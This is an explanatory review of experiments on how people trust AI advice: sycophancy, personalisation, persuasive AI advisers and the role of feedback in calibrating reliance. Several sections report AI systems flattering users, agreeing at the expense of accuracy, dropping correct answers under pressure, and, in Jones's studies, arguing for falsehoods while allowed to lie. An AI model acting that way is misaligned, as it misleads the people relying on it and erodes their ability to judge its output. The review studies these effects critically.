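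After one session, both personalised groups said they were less willing to act on the model's suggestions than the group without personalisation. One of these groups used a model with a memory, but on the first day that memory was empty, and the model differed from the ordinary one only in being instructed to personalise. The early reluctance in that group must therefore have come from how the model behaved under those instructions, not from stored information about the user. Akbulut and colleagues think that a model which seems to know the user too soon may feel presumptuous. Willingness rose in every group over the five days, fastest in the group whose model had the questionnaire profile.

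After the last conversation, the researchers asked participants to list new uses for a paperclip, a task designed to measure overreliance. Participants could copy from 20 AI suggestions. The researchers considered ten of these plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten impossible, such as slicing bread. They promised participants 10 cents for each valid use, plus $2 for a full list of 20 valid ones. Compared with the group without personalisation, people whose model had a memory accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions on average, and those whose model had a profile accepted 0.17 more. Neither difference was significant, and the margins of error rule out an increase of much more than half a suggestion out of ten.

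The group with the memory also accepted about 0.5 more of the plausible suggestions (p = 0.027). Taken at face value, this would mean slightly better discernment (about 3.6 percentage points). But the comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of tests they ran.

This is the only one of these experiments that distinguishes good suggestions from bad, but the task is a rough measure of overreliance. Some of the "impossible" uses are possible, since a magnetised paperclip does work as a compass needle. Participants who had given up on a perfect list also lost nothing by adding a doubtful suggestion that might earn another 10 cents. Everyone got the same suggestions, which had nothing to do with relationships. The task therefore tests whether five days of personal conversation make people less critical of an impersonal list, but not whether they would accept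 a bad suggestion more readily if the AI had tailored it to their lives.

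## Does advice feel insightful because it is good or because it reflects the user?

Suppose the consulting manager had mentioned, when asking for the draft, that the retailer seemed to have one warehouse too many. The draft then recommends closing a warehouse, and the manager feels that the model has grasped the client's problem. Perceived insight is this impression that advice shows real understanding of the user or their problem. The retailer may well have too many warehouses, but if the model has only restated the manager's guess in better prose, the draft adds no evidence for it.

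Advice can reflect its readers by describing them in terms they like or recognise, or by agreeing with what they already think. Researchers call it sycophancy when a language model agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism.

The experiments described here measured whether people thought the advice was good, trusted the adviser, found a statement personal or felt understood. None directly measured how insightful people found the advice. A user may feel thoroughly understood by an adviser who tells them nothing new, so these related impressions do not necessarily show that the advice felt insightful.

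### Statements that suit almost anyone

The Barnum effect, or Forer effect, is the tendency to accept vague, general statements as accurate descriptions of oneself. "You enjoy company, but you sometimes need time alone" fits nearly everybody, but it may seem perceptive to someone who thinks it was written about them. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer showed that people rated generic personality statements as highly accurate when they believed the statements were tailored to them. Later studies found that people also rated favourable descriptions as more accurate than unfavourable ones, and thought the source of the favourable descriptions was more skilled.

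*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the effect of favourable wording in predictions that people believed came from an AI. The 238 participants answered questionnaires about astrology and personality, then played a ten-round investment game in which they divided $10,000 of virtual money among high-, medium- and low-risk investments. Afterwards they read predictions about their future investing, supposedly based on an AI's analysis, on astrology and on their personality.

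The predictions were fictitious. Chance alone decided whether a participant received favourable ones, such as being a rational investor with higher returns, or unfavourable ones, such as being an impulsive investor with lower returns. Participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7. Lee's estimates for the AI predictions, adjusted for differences between participants, were:

| Rating | Favourable | Unfavourable | Difference in points | Difference in per cent |
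|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 5.50 | 3.88 | 1.62 | 42% |
| Validity | 5.20 | 3.83 | 1.37 | 36% |
| Reliability | 4.30 | 3.39 | 0.91 | 27% |
| Usefulness | 4.53 | 3.72 | 0.81 | 22% |

The percentages depend on where the scale starts. If the same ratings ran from 0 to 6, the increase in validity would be 48%. The differences of 0.8 to 1.6 points are a better guide, and they are large for a seven-point scale. Favourable wording had about the same effect on the predictions from astrology and personality, so the effect isn't specific to AI.

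The personalisation result is the most striking, because the favourable predictions used no more information about the player than the unfavourable ones. However, participants knew how they had played. Those who had spread the money carefully had good reason to reject the word "impulsive", and many people may have played that way. Lee did not compare the predictions with each person's play, so some of the gap may come from people correctly noticing which description fitted. Lee also did not run the classic test of the Barnum effect, which presents the same text as personal to some participants and general to others.

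Participants who scored higher on tests of reflective thinking were only slightly less swayed by favourable wording when they judged reliability. When they judged validity, the difference was not significant.

The effect does not always appear. In an experiment Lee cites, people rated personalised film recommendations no higher than ordinary ones. People know their own taste in films, which may make a recommendation easier to judge than a forecast of their future behaviour.

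The chat around a business proposal often describes the reader, though the proposal itself rarely does. A comment like "You clearly know this client well" would suit almost any consultant who has mentioned a client. It could still add to the feeling of being catered for, which many users of a generic assistant reported in the marketing experiment.

### Agreement makes advice seem better

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 US adults on personal conflicts. Two used four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants imagined being the poster and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum.

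According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the approving replies were GPT-4o's own. The researchers then had the model rewrite each reply to reach the opposite verdict in the same style, so differences in fluency are unlikely to explain the results.

In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. In all three experiments, participants rated the approving AI's replies about 9–15% higher in quality (0.46 to 0.90 points on a seven-point scale). They also trusted the approving AI more. In the two experiments with reported percentages, trust in its capability was 6–8% higher and trust in its integrity was 6–9% higher.

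In the Reddit experiments, people gave higher ratings to the advice that was worse by the forum's standard. A forum's verdict is less solid than a calculation of trucking costs, but it is independent of what the participant thought. The live conversations had no such standard. The researchers instructed one AI to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified, whatever the user had done, so some participants who liked the approving AI may have been in the right.

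One of the Reddit experiments also varied tone separately from the verdict, making some replies warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Warmth did not significantly affect how participants rated the quality of a reply or how far they thought they were in the right. It mattered only for trust in the AI's integrity, which approval increased less when the tone was warm. This fits the earlier finding by Eder and colleagues that people trusted an assistant more when it shared their opinion, but not when it shared their personality.

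Approval also changed what people did next. Participants who read an approving reply rated themselves as more in the right, by 1.6 to 2.1 points on a 7-point scale. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who read a disapproving reply. Telling participants that a person had written the reply raised their ratings of it but did not change its influence on them. As with tailored investment advice, people's opinion of the adviser was a poor guide to how much the advice affected them.

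According to the preprint, participants who talked to a sycophantic AI often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They did so about as often as participants whose AI disapproved of them. So a user's praise for an assistant's objectivity is not evidence that the assistant formed an independent view.

These experiments compared approval only with disapproval, so the gap in ratings could come from people rewarding agreement, penalizing scolding, or both. Cheng and colleagues considered using neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

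### Feeling understood

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI, which supported the user's views, with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. A second pass by the model removed any leftover approval from the neutral AI's replies. Both AIs had the same instructions on tone and formatting, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of agreement.

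In one of their experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two and then rated the support they had received:

| Kind of support | Advantage of the sycophantic AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.73 |
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.54 |
| Certainty (confidence and clarity on next steps) | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice and new perspectives) | 0.07 (not significant) |

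In this experiment, agreement made people feel better understood and more certain, but they did not think they had received better practical advice or more new perspectives. Either kind of impression might lead a manager to call a draft insightful, because it could capture what they were trying to say or point out something they had missed. People seem able to tell the two apart when a questionnaire asks about them separately, but a single question about quality, like the one Cheng and colleagues used, may mix them together.

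People's choices follow the same pattern. Another 500 participants had short conversations with sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, without being told which was which. When asked which they wanted to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than participants who chose another AI to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging AI more often said it gave objective advice.

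A longer experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an AI had up to twelve conversations with it about personal matters. They felt slightly more understood over time with both the neutral and the sycophantic AI, but the feeling started higher and rose faster with the sycophantic one. Neither AI kept any memory of earlier conversations, so the growth cannot have come from stored information about the user.

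The sycophantic group also found their conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, and intended more strongly to act on the advice. Ratings of helpfulness did not grow over the three weeks, and they may partly reflect comfort. The intentions are more worrying, because the researchers had chosen topics on which the user was doing or considering something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep. But the experiment did not assess whether the advice was right, and people may care less about feeling understood when they want a cost estimate than when they want help with a friendship.

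### An assistant told to put accuracy first

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) examined what happens when a developer makes an assistant less agreeable. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement, made one mildly and one strongly sycophantic, and left the fourth with its default behaviour.

Tests without human participants confirmed that the versions differed. On questions about language research, where an even-handed model would agree with the user half the time, the accuracy-first version agreed with the user's stated view in 55% of cases, the default version in 72%, and the strongly sycophantic version in 90%. All four versions scored 53–54% on a standard test of general knowledge, so the instructions had almost no effect on it.

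The default model also favored users' own work. The researchers compared its feedback on the same arguments, mathematics and poems with and without the user claiming to have written them. Excluding ties, the feedback was more positive with the claim in 79.5% of cases, compared with 64.4% for the accuracy-first version, which is still well above 50%. A manager who wants candid comments on a proposal might do better not to mention who wrote it.

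In the first of two experiments with people, 200 US adults discussed three topics with one of the assistants: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards they rated the conversation on five-point scales. The accuracy-first assistant did worst. Its adjusted ratings differed from those of the others by:

| Compared with | Respect | Satisfaction | Trust |
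|---|---|---|---|
| Default | −0.78 | −0.64 | −0.52 |
| Mildly sycophantic | −0.71 | −0.47 | not significant |
| Strongly sycophantic | −0.81 | −0.52 | not significant |

The default model was already agreeable, and neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher on any of these ratings. Removing sycophancy, however, reduced approval.

All four assistants changed people's opinions at about the same rate, in roughly 37% of discussions. But people became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant, compared with 3.6% with the default. The overall difference among the assistants on this measure narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.056). If the effect is real, it might be a benefit, since a good adviser should sometimes leave people less sure. These topics have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the doubts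 were justified.

These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in one set of tasks and approval in another, so no participant rated an accurate answer against an inaccurate one. They also didn't separate agreement from manner. They instructed the accuracy-first assistant to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, so participants may have felt less respected because it disagreed with them or because it was curt.

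The survey also included a question on whether the conversation had "helped me think more deeply about the topic". This question comes closer to measuring perceived insight than any of the ratings above, but Naveed and Fain do not report the answers.

### Feedback on an email

The second experiment was closer to office work. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email without help, then revised it after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four assistants, which could comment but not rewrite. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored every draft from 0 to 5 with no information about which assistant had commented on it or whether it was a first or final version.

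| Assistant | Average improvement in score | Average words added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 0.34 | 14.7 |
| Default | 0.29 | 8.9 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 0.32 | 6.7 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 0.24 | 8.8 |

The emails improved slightly in every group. People with the accuracy-first assistant added more words than those with the mildly sycophantic one, but final quality did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.96). This experiment collected no ratings of respect, satisfaction or trust. The evidence that people like an accuracy-first assistant less therefore comes only from discussions of opinions, and people may mind bluntness less when they are getting help with editing.

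The null result for quality is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy-first assistant's advantage over the default runs from −0.13 to 0.18 points. These differences are small on a five-point scale, but the average improvement from all the feedback was only 0.30 points. The data are therefore compatible with the accuracy-first assistant increasing the benefit of feedback by more than half.

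The study may have left little room for a difference to appear. Nearly two-thirds of the participants described their written English as advanced, and the tasks came from preparation materials for a test of English as a foreign language. The scores depended on grammar, vocabulary, tone and whether the email achieved its purpose. All the assistants were also told to point out such problems, which may have restrained even the sycophantic ones.

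More importantly, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a flattering assistant would leave a professional's factual mistake in place. Someone writing an email about headphones knows what arrived in the parcel, so the assistant has few mistaken beliefs to agree with. The consulting manager's draft depends on a belief about warehouses that may be false, and a grader judging only style would give it full marks even if that belief were wrong.

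### What agreement is worth

Agreement is evidence only if the adviser would have disagreed with a mistaken view. Suppose that 70% of a manager's hunches about clients are right, and that an assistant always agrees with the right ones. If it also agrees with a share *s* of the wrong ones, the chance that a hunch is right once the assistant has agreed is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × *s*).

One of Naveed and Fain's tests gives a rough idea of *s*. A simulated user repeatedly challenged the assistant's answers and argued for an incorrect alternative. The table treats the share of answers that were wrong at the end as the share of wrong hunches the assistant would endorse:

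| Assistant | Wrong answers after pressure | Chance that an endorsed hunch is right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 18% | 93% |
| Default | 40% | 85% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 55% | 81% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 91% | 72% |

On these numbers, agreement from the strongly sycophantic assistant gives the manager almost no new information, because the hunch already had a 70% chance of being right. Agreement from the accuracy-first assistant is the most informative, though participants liked that assistant least.

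The figures are only illustrative because they come from a small model and a user who keeps arguing, and they include some answers the model would have got wrong anyway. When the user merely questioned a correct answer, the strongly sycophantic version switched to a wrong one only 15% of the time. A manager who mentions a hunch once may therefore get a more independent answer than one who insists on it.

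In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had novices debug machine-learning models with help from more and less sycophantic assistants. Participants who used the highly sycophantic assistant performed poorly. It could reinforce their misconceptions and lead them to rely on it too much, and most did not notice that it was sycophantic.

This experiment comes closest of these to testing professional competence, and its result differs from that of the email study, perhaps because the tasks differ. A person who blames the wrong part of a program will keep looking in the wrong place if the assistant agrees, whereas someone whose email gets too much praise still has a usable email. The warehouse proposal resembles the debugging task in that everything after the first wrong assumption depends on it. But Bo and colleagues studied novices, who had less knowledge than an experienced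 consultant to help them resist a bad suggestion.

### When flattery stops working

People do notice some sycophancy, particularly when it comes with praise. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied praise and agreement independently. In their experiment, 224 US adults discussed driverless cars with an assistant based on GPT-4o. It opened with a balanced overview, then either stayed balanced or came round to the participant's view, and it was either complimentary or neutral in tone. Participants rated how authentic it seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7:

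| Tone | Stayed balanced | Came round to the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreement made the complimentary assistant seem less authentic and the neutral one seem more authentic (p = 0.033 for the difference between these effects). If the results had been averaged over both tones, agreement would have appeared to make no difference. One participant compared the complimentary, agreeable assistant to a "yes man" and said "you tend not to take them seriously".

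The neutral assistant that changed its position drew a different reaction. One participant did not suspect that its agreement was programmed and explained, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". The researchers had instructed the assistant to side with whatever the user thought. This is a single comment, but it shows how a person can mistake programmed agreement for an independent judgement of their view. A professional who asks a model for a neutral, businesslike tone may avoid the compliments but find the agreement harder to discount.

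Sun and Wang conclude that flattery combined with agreement lowers trust, but their evidence is indirect. The combination made the assistant seem less authentic, and people who found it less authentic trusted it less. Sun and Wang did not assign perceived authenticity at random, so something else may explain that link. Agreement also made participants less irritated and defensive, and those who felt less so tended to trust the assistant's competence more. The net effect on trust is therefore less clear than the effect on authenticity.

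The amount of approval matters too. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote replies to work and personal conflicts at five levels of validation: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. An affirmative reply offered polite, limited support, while a hyper-sycophantic one glorified the user's perspective. They analysed 502 questionnaires about work conflicts and 501 about personal ones.

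People trusted the AI more and rated it as more competent when its replies were neutral or affirmative than when they were critical or sycophantic. The drop for sycophantic replies was clearest in work conflicts and disagreements about tasks. Warmth ratings also usually peaked with affirmative replies, but in personal disputes about relationships they rose again with the most sycophantic replies, perhaps because people took lavish support as comfort.

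This pattern helps reconcile the other results. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with outright disapproval, which also did badly in Yu and Rau's study. Naveed and Fain's default model was already agreeable, so it may have been near the top of the curve, with nothing to gain from added sycophancy. If so, an assistant optimized only for high ratings of its competence at work should be supportive but far from gushing.

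However, Yu and Rau's participants were unusually well placed to spot excess because they read a series of replies and could compare them. The questionnaire also asked whether the AI was "just telling me what I wanted to hear", which may have made them suspicious. The novices who debugged programs with a sycophantic assistant were in a more ordinary situation, and most of them did not notice the sycophancy.

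## Do users learn from experience when to distrust an AI?

The novices who failed to notice a sycophantic assistant had only just started using it. A consulting manager who uses the same model for months has more chances to find out where it goes wrong. But people can learn only from mistakes they discover, and polished proposals give few signs of which figures are wrong. Researchers have tested how much knowing about mistakes matters by telling some people which advice was wrong and leaving others to work it out themselves.

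### An adviser with a track record

In the first of four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people kept following an assistant that was always wrong, even though they rated it as unreliable. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when somebody moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it goes down). The questions were hard enough that students got about half of them right, no better than guessing.

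Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant in two of the four, however often it was right, so participants could not judge its quality by whether it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer.

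In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, another 128 did not. The share who switched on the final question was:

| Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, people relied less on the adviser that had misled them, but still more than the roughly 40% the researchers expected by chance on such an uncertain question. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right every time.

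The students without feedback had noticed a difference between the advisers. In the early conversations, which covered questions they felt sure about, the always-wrong adviser changed their minds in 53% of disagreements, compared with 83% for the always-right one. Afterwards, they also estimated that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes. But they didn't act on this difference when answering the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

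In some older experiments, people learned to judge human advisers without feedback. The advice was often a number, and an implausible one, such as 1450 for the date of the US Constitution, can suggest that the adviser is unreliable. A choice between two options offers fewer such clues, and a fluent argument can make an odd answer sound reasonable.

### Talking people out of a right answer

Experiment 3 was a harder test. The 420 students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not, and the final question was the one each had answered most confidently and correctly. Their average confidence in that answer was 95%, and the adviser always argued against it. Some students had a conversation, while others saw only a one-line hint stating the supposed answer. The share who switched to the wrong answer was:

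| Form of advice | Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| Hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

The AI's record again mattered only with feedback. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Conversations were much more persuasive than hints, but a good record made both more persuasive, and the researchers found no clear sign that conversation built extra trust from one question to the next.

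Feedback protected students from the bad adviser but made them more likely to follow the good adviser when it was wrong. Among students whose adviser had been right four times, 67% of those who knew this gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't. The comparison was unplanned, but with around 50 people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Students had correctly learned that the adviser was usually right, but not how to tell when it was wrong. The manager has the same difficulty with a model that usually writes sound proposals.

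Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out with high trust in AI advisers and then lose trust rather than gain it. The high persuasion rates in the first conversations support this, but the gap between 67% and 38% suggests that a confirmed good record can also increase trust, at least when people start out sure of their own answer.

### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, 263 US adults received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone got feedback. Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. On the final question, where the adviser always disagreed, the results were:

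| Adviser | Always right before | Right half the time before |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

A good record greatly helped the AI but made no significant difference for the human advisers. This doesn't mean that people trust AI more than experts, because these advisers were strangers who had just taken the same quiz, and the researchers told them which side to argue. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI.

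People were better at recognizing when human advisers were wrong than when the AI was. Human advisers persuaded them 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, a discernment of 32 percentage points. The AI persuaded them 78% and 63% of the time, a discernment of 15 points, but the difference between the two kinds of adviser was not statistically significant.

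Across all four experiments, people distinguished the AI's true claims from its false ones only when they were confident in their own answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that telling the truth gave the AI an advantage of about one percentage point with people who were 50% confident and 17 points with people who were 90% confident. Professionals asking about their own field may be that confident. But people often consult a model because they are unsure, and even when participants were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time.

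### Flattery and careful thinking

The researchers also had a language model label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. Flattery had the strongest link with successful persuasion. When the AI's opening message flattered the participant, the odds of persuading them were 2.5 times as high, which would raise a 70% chance to about 85%. The analysis controlled for whether the participant's first message disagreed or asked probing questions. However, the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so people who were already inclined to agree may have drawn more compliments. Flattery also wasn't essential, since GPT-5 used it in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and still persuaded most people.

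Students who scored higher on need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking, were slightly harder to persuade. A student one standard deviation above the average switched about four percentage points less often. This effect narrowly missed significance after correction, but a similar effect on confidence remained significant. Students who rated themselves more expert in the subject were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of these self-ratings were "advanced", so this result is weak evidence about real experts, but professionals also miss planted errors in their own field, so expertise alone is not enough protection.

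These persuasion rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. The adviser was instructed to win the argument, whereas an everyday assistant often gives way when a user pushes back. The quiz questions were difficult and personally unimportant, the participants in the first three experiments were all students, and nobody was rewarded for correct answers. All five conversations took place in one session. The effect of feedback is better supported than the absolute rates because it recurred under random assignment and on questions that students had felt sure about. However, the researchers tested the absence of feedback only on students.

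### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone who distrusts an answer can leave the question open. In a proposal, they might write that the saving depends on trucking costs the team has not yet estimated. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still leave questions open when an AI offers them an answer.

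The five experiments had 3,132 participants. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants declined 36% of the questions without an AI and 6% when they could consult one. In a replication with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

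Three further experiments added money. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The third study reminded them of this before every question:

| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", no payment | 32% | 2% |
| "I don't know", payment for accuracy | 41% | 8% |
| Correct, no payment | 28% | 11% |
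| Correct, payment for accuracy | 27% | 16% |

People with the AI answered more questions and got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. They were also far more confident. In the second study, which asked about confidence, the average without payment was 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared unprompted, as it does in many search engines.

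Saying "I don't know" less often can be reasonable if there is no penalty for a wrong answer, or if a source that is usually right supplies an answer. The payment rule removed the first reason, because under it people should answer only if they think they are more likely right than wrong. If the percentages in the table are shares of all six questions, participants who had both the AI and the payment rule got about one question right and four and a half wrong, for an average loss of 36 cents. Those without the AI lost about 3 cents, so a person who answered "I don't know" to every question would have done better than either group.

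Payment led participants to consult the AI on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, get more answers right and decline slightly more often. The sums were tiny, so larger stakes, such as a professional's reputation, might have a stronger effect, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not test this.

### What always-wrong advice cannot measure

If an AI is usually right, following it is often sensible, so researchers can't easily tell good judgement from blind trust. Marcoccia and colleagues avoided this problem by making the advice almost always wrong, so that nearly every case of following it was overreliance. But this meant they could not measure calibration, which also depends on how people treat correct advice.

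Suppose, with invented numbers, that paying for accuracy lowers the acceptance of wrong advice from 80% to 60%. This could happen in two ways:

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without payment | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| With payment, warier of everything | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| With payment, better at judging | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

A study in which all the advice is wrong provides only the middle column, so it can't distinguish the second row from the third. The difference matters a lot when errors are rare. If an AI were right 95 times in 100, the warier users would reject 19 more correct answers for each additional wrong one they rejected.

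Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that people might be either more or less willing to say "I don't know" when using an AI that is usually correct. Their film questions were also unusually likely to make one particular model answer incorrectly. When they gave the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often answered the others correctly.

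Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, mixed correct and wrong advice. Participants solved reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is usually wrong, and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the third of their experiments, 450 people took part. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. On the puzzles for which people opened the chat, the results were:

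| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Discernment | 7.6 points | 34.5 points |

Participants became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, not just warier, since they followed the correct advice slightly more often. They still accepted more than half of the wrong advice. The experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of money, because every participant got both or neither.

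The same treatment raised accuracy from 42% to 64% on a short puzzle that participants solved without AI, so they may have rejected more wrong advice because they were working out more of the answers themselves. Doing the same with a four-page proposal would be slow. In all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with a greater need for cognition were again less affected by whether the AI was right or wrong.

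In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes a good system as one that "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". The article adds that workers in fields such as law and management consulting may gradually lose their ability to reason independently if they keep deferring to AI. This worry is reasonable, but Shaw and Nave's experiments did not follow anyone over time.

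### Trust during a writing session

Writing tasks rarely have a right answer that a researcher can reveal after each attempt. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) followed 302 people as they wrote a short argumentative essay with help from GPT-4.1. Participants had 30 minutes, and the best tenth of the essays earned a bonus. Before each prompt, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them and how confident they were that they could finish the essay alone.

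Trust rose by about 0.11 points with each exchange, while confidence fell by about 0.12. Participants averaged between four and five exchanges, so each rating moved by roughly half a point over the session. Most people changed less than average. Trust was stable for 77% of participants and rose by at least two points for 16%. Confidence was stable for 57%, fell by at least two points for 28%, and dipped but recovered for 11%.

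The scale accounts for part of this pattern. Trust rose mainly among people who began with little, but those who began at 6 or 7 could not have gone up two points. Most people also started out confident, so their confidence had more room to fall than to rise. Because everyone used the model, the study can't show whether half an hour on a timed essay would have lowered their confidence even without it.

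People whose confidence fell asked the model to edit their text more often than those whose confidence stayed stable, and their essays contained more of the model's wording. People whose confidence recovered asked for comments on their drafts more often than those whose confidence did not. Asking for comments may preserve a writer's confidence, or confident writers may prefer comments to rewrites.

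Park and colleagues suggest that because writing has no single correct answer, users judge it by its fluency and coherence, and so count each smooth reply as another success. If so, users could come to trust a model without anyone checking its facts. The study did not test this explanation or compare trust with the quality of the help. Some of the rise in trust may have been justified, since initially sceptical users could have discovered that GPT-4.1 writes decent essays.

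Participants in the five-day trial of relationship advice also rated the model as more competent over time, although nobody told them whether the advice was good. Reliance did not rise in the same way among Jones's students who got no feedback, but it started so high that it had little room to rise.

### What people say they do after false output

Ryser and colleagues asked 187 ChatGPT users about their experiences, and 68% said they had encountered hallucinations. Asked how this had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a significant one. Few stopped using ChatGPT. One user went back to "normal 'googling'" for information, and another became more suspicious but used it as much as before.

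A user's trust can stay the same and still be well calibrated if they expected mistakes all along. Some participants clearly had not, because they lost trust during the survey itself, when the researchers showed them an example of a hallucination. One participant, who had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust". That person may have met false output before without recognising it. Another 14% of users were not sure whether they had met any.

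Of Ryser and colleagues' participants, 38% said they always verified ChatGPT's output, 51% said selectively and 11% said never. The first figure is probably too high, because some participants who claimed to verify everything also said they relied on its summaries uncritically. The researchers cite an industry survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI content, and only 27% did in Germany, where most of their own participants lived.

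Selective checking works only if people choose the right answers to check. One participant explained, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". This habit would catch an invented court case with an absurd name, but not the reply that mistook a diabetic emergency for a stomach bug, an error most of the physicians missed. It also distorts what users learn, because they find mostly obvious errors and may conclude that the model's mistakes are easy to spot.

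### Code that fails a test and a memo that never does

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in real life may come late, may reflect many other causes, or may never come at all. Professional tasks differ widely in this respect:

| Task | When the result appears | What else could explain a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Code with an automated test | Within seconds or minutes | A faulty test |
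| Forecast of next month's sales | Within weeks | Bad weather, or a competitor's promotion |
| Bid for a contract | Within weeks or months | Price, or the client's budget |
| Strategy memo | After months or years, if ever | Fuel prices, demand, or poor execution by the client |

A programmer who asks a model for a function and runs the tests is in nearly the same position as Jones's students who received feedback. Failed tests reveal errors promptly, and after a few dozen functions the programmer has a fair idea which kinds of code the model handles badly. Passing is weaker evidence because tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, so code that passes may still be insecure or solve the wrong problem.

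Quick feedback helps only if users make use of it. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), Riedl and Bogert tracked chess players who could get feedback from an AI and found that whether the players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to engage with it.

The manager's memo is at the other extreme. If the retailer closes a warehouse in the summer, its freight bills will start to rise in the autumn, when the manager may be working for another client. Fuel prices and order volumes will have changed too, and nobody will know what the bills would have been with both warehouses open. If the retailer rejects the proposal, the missing trucking costs may never be discovered.

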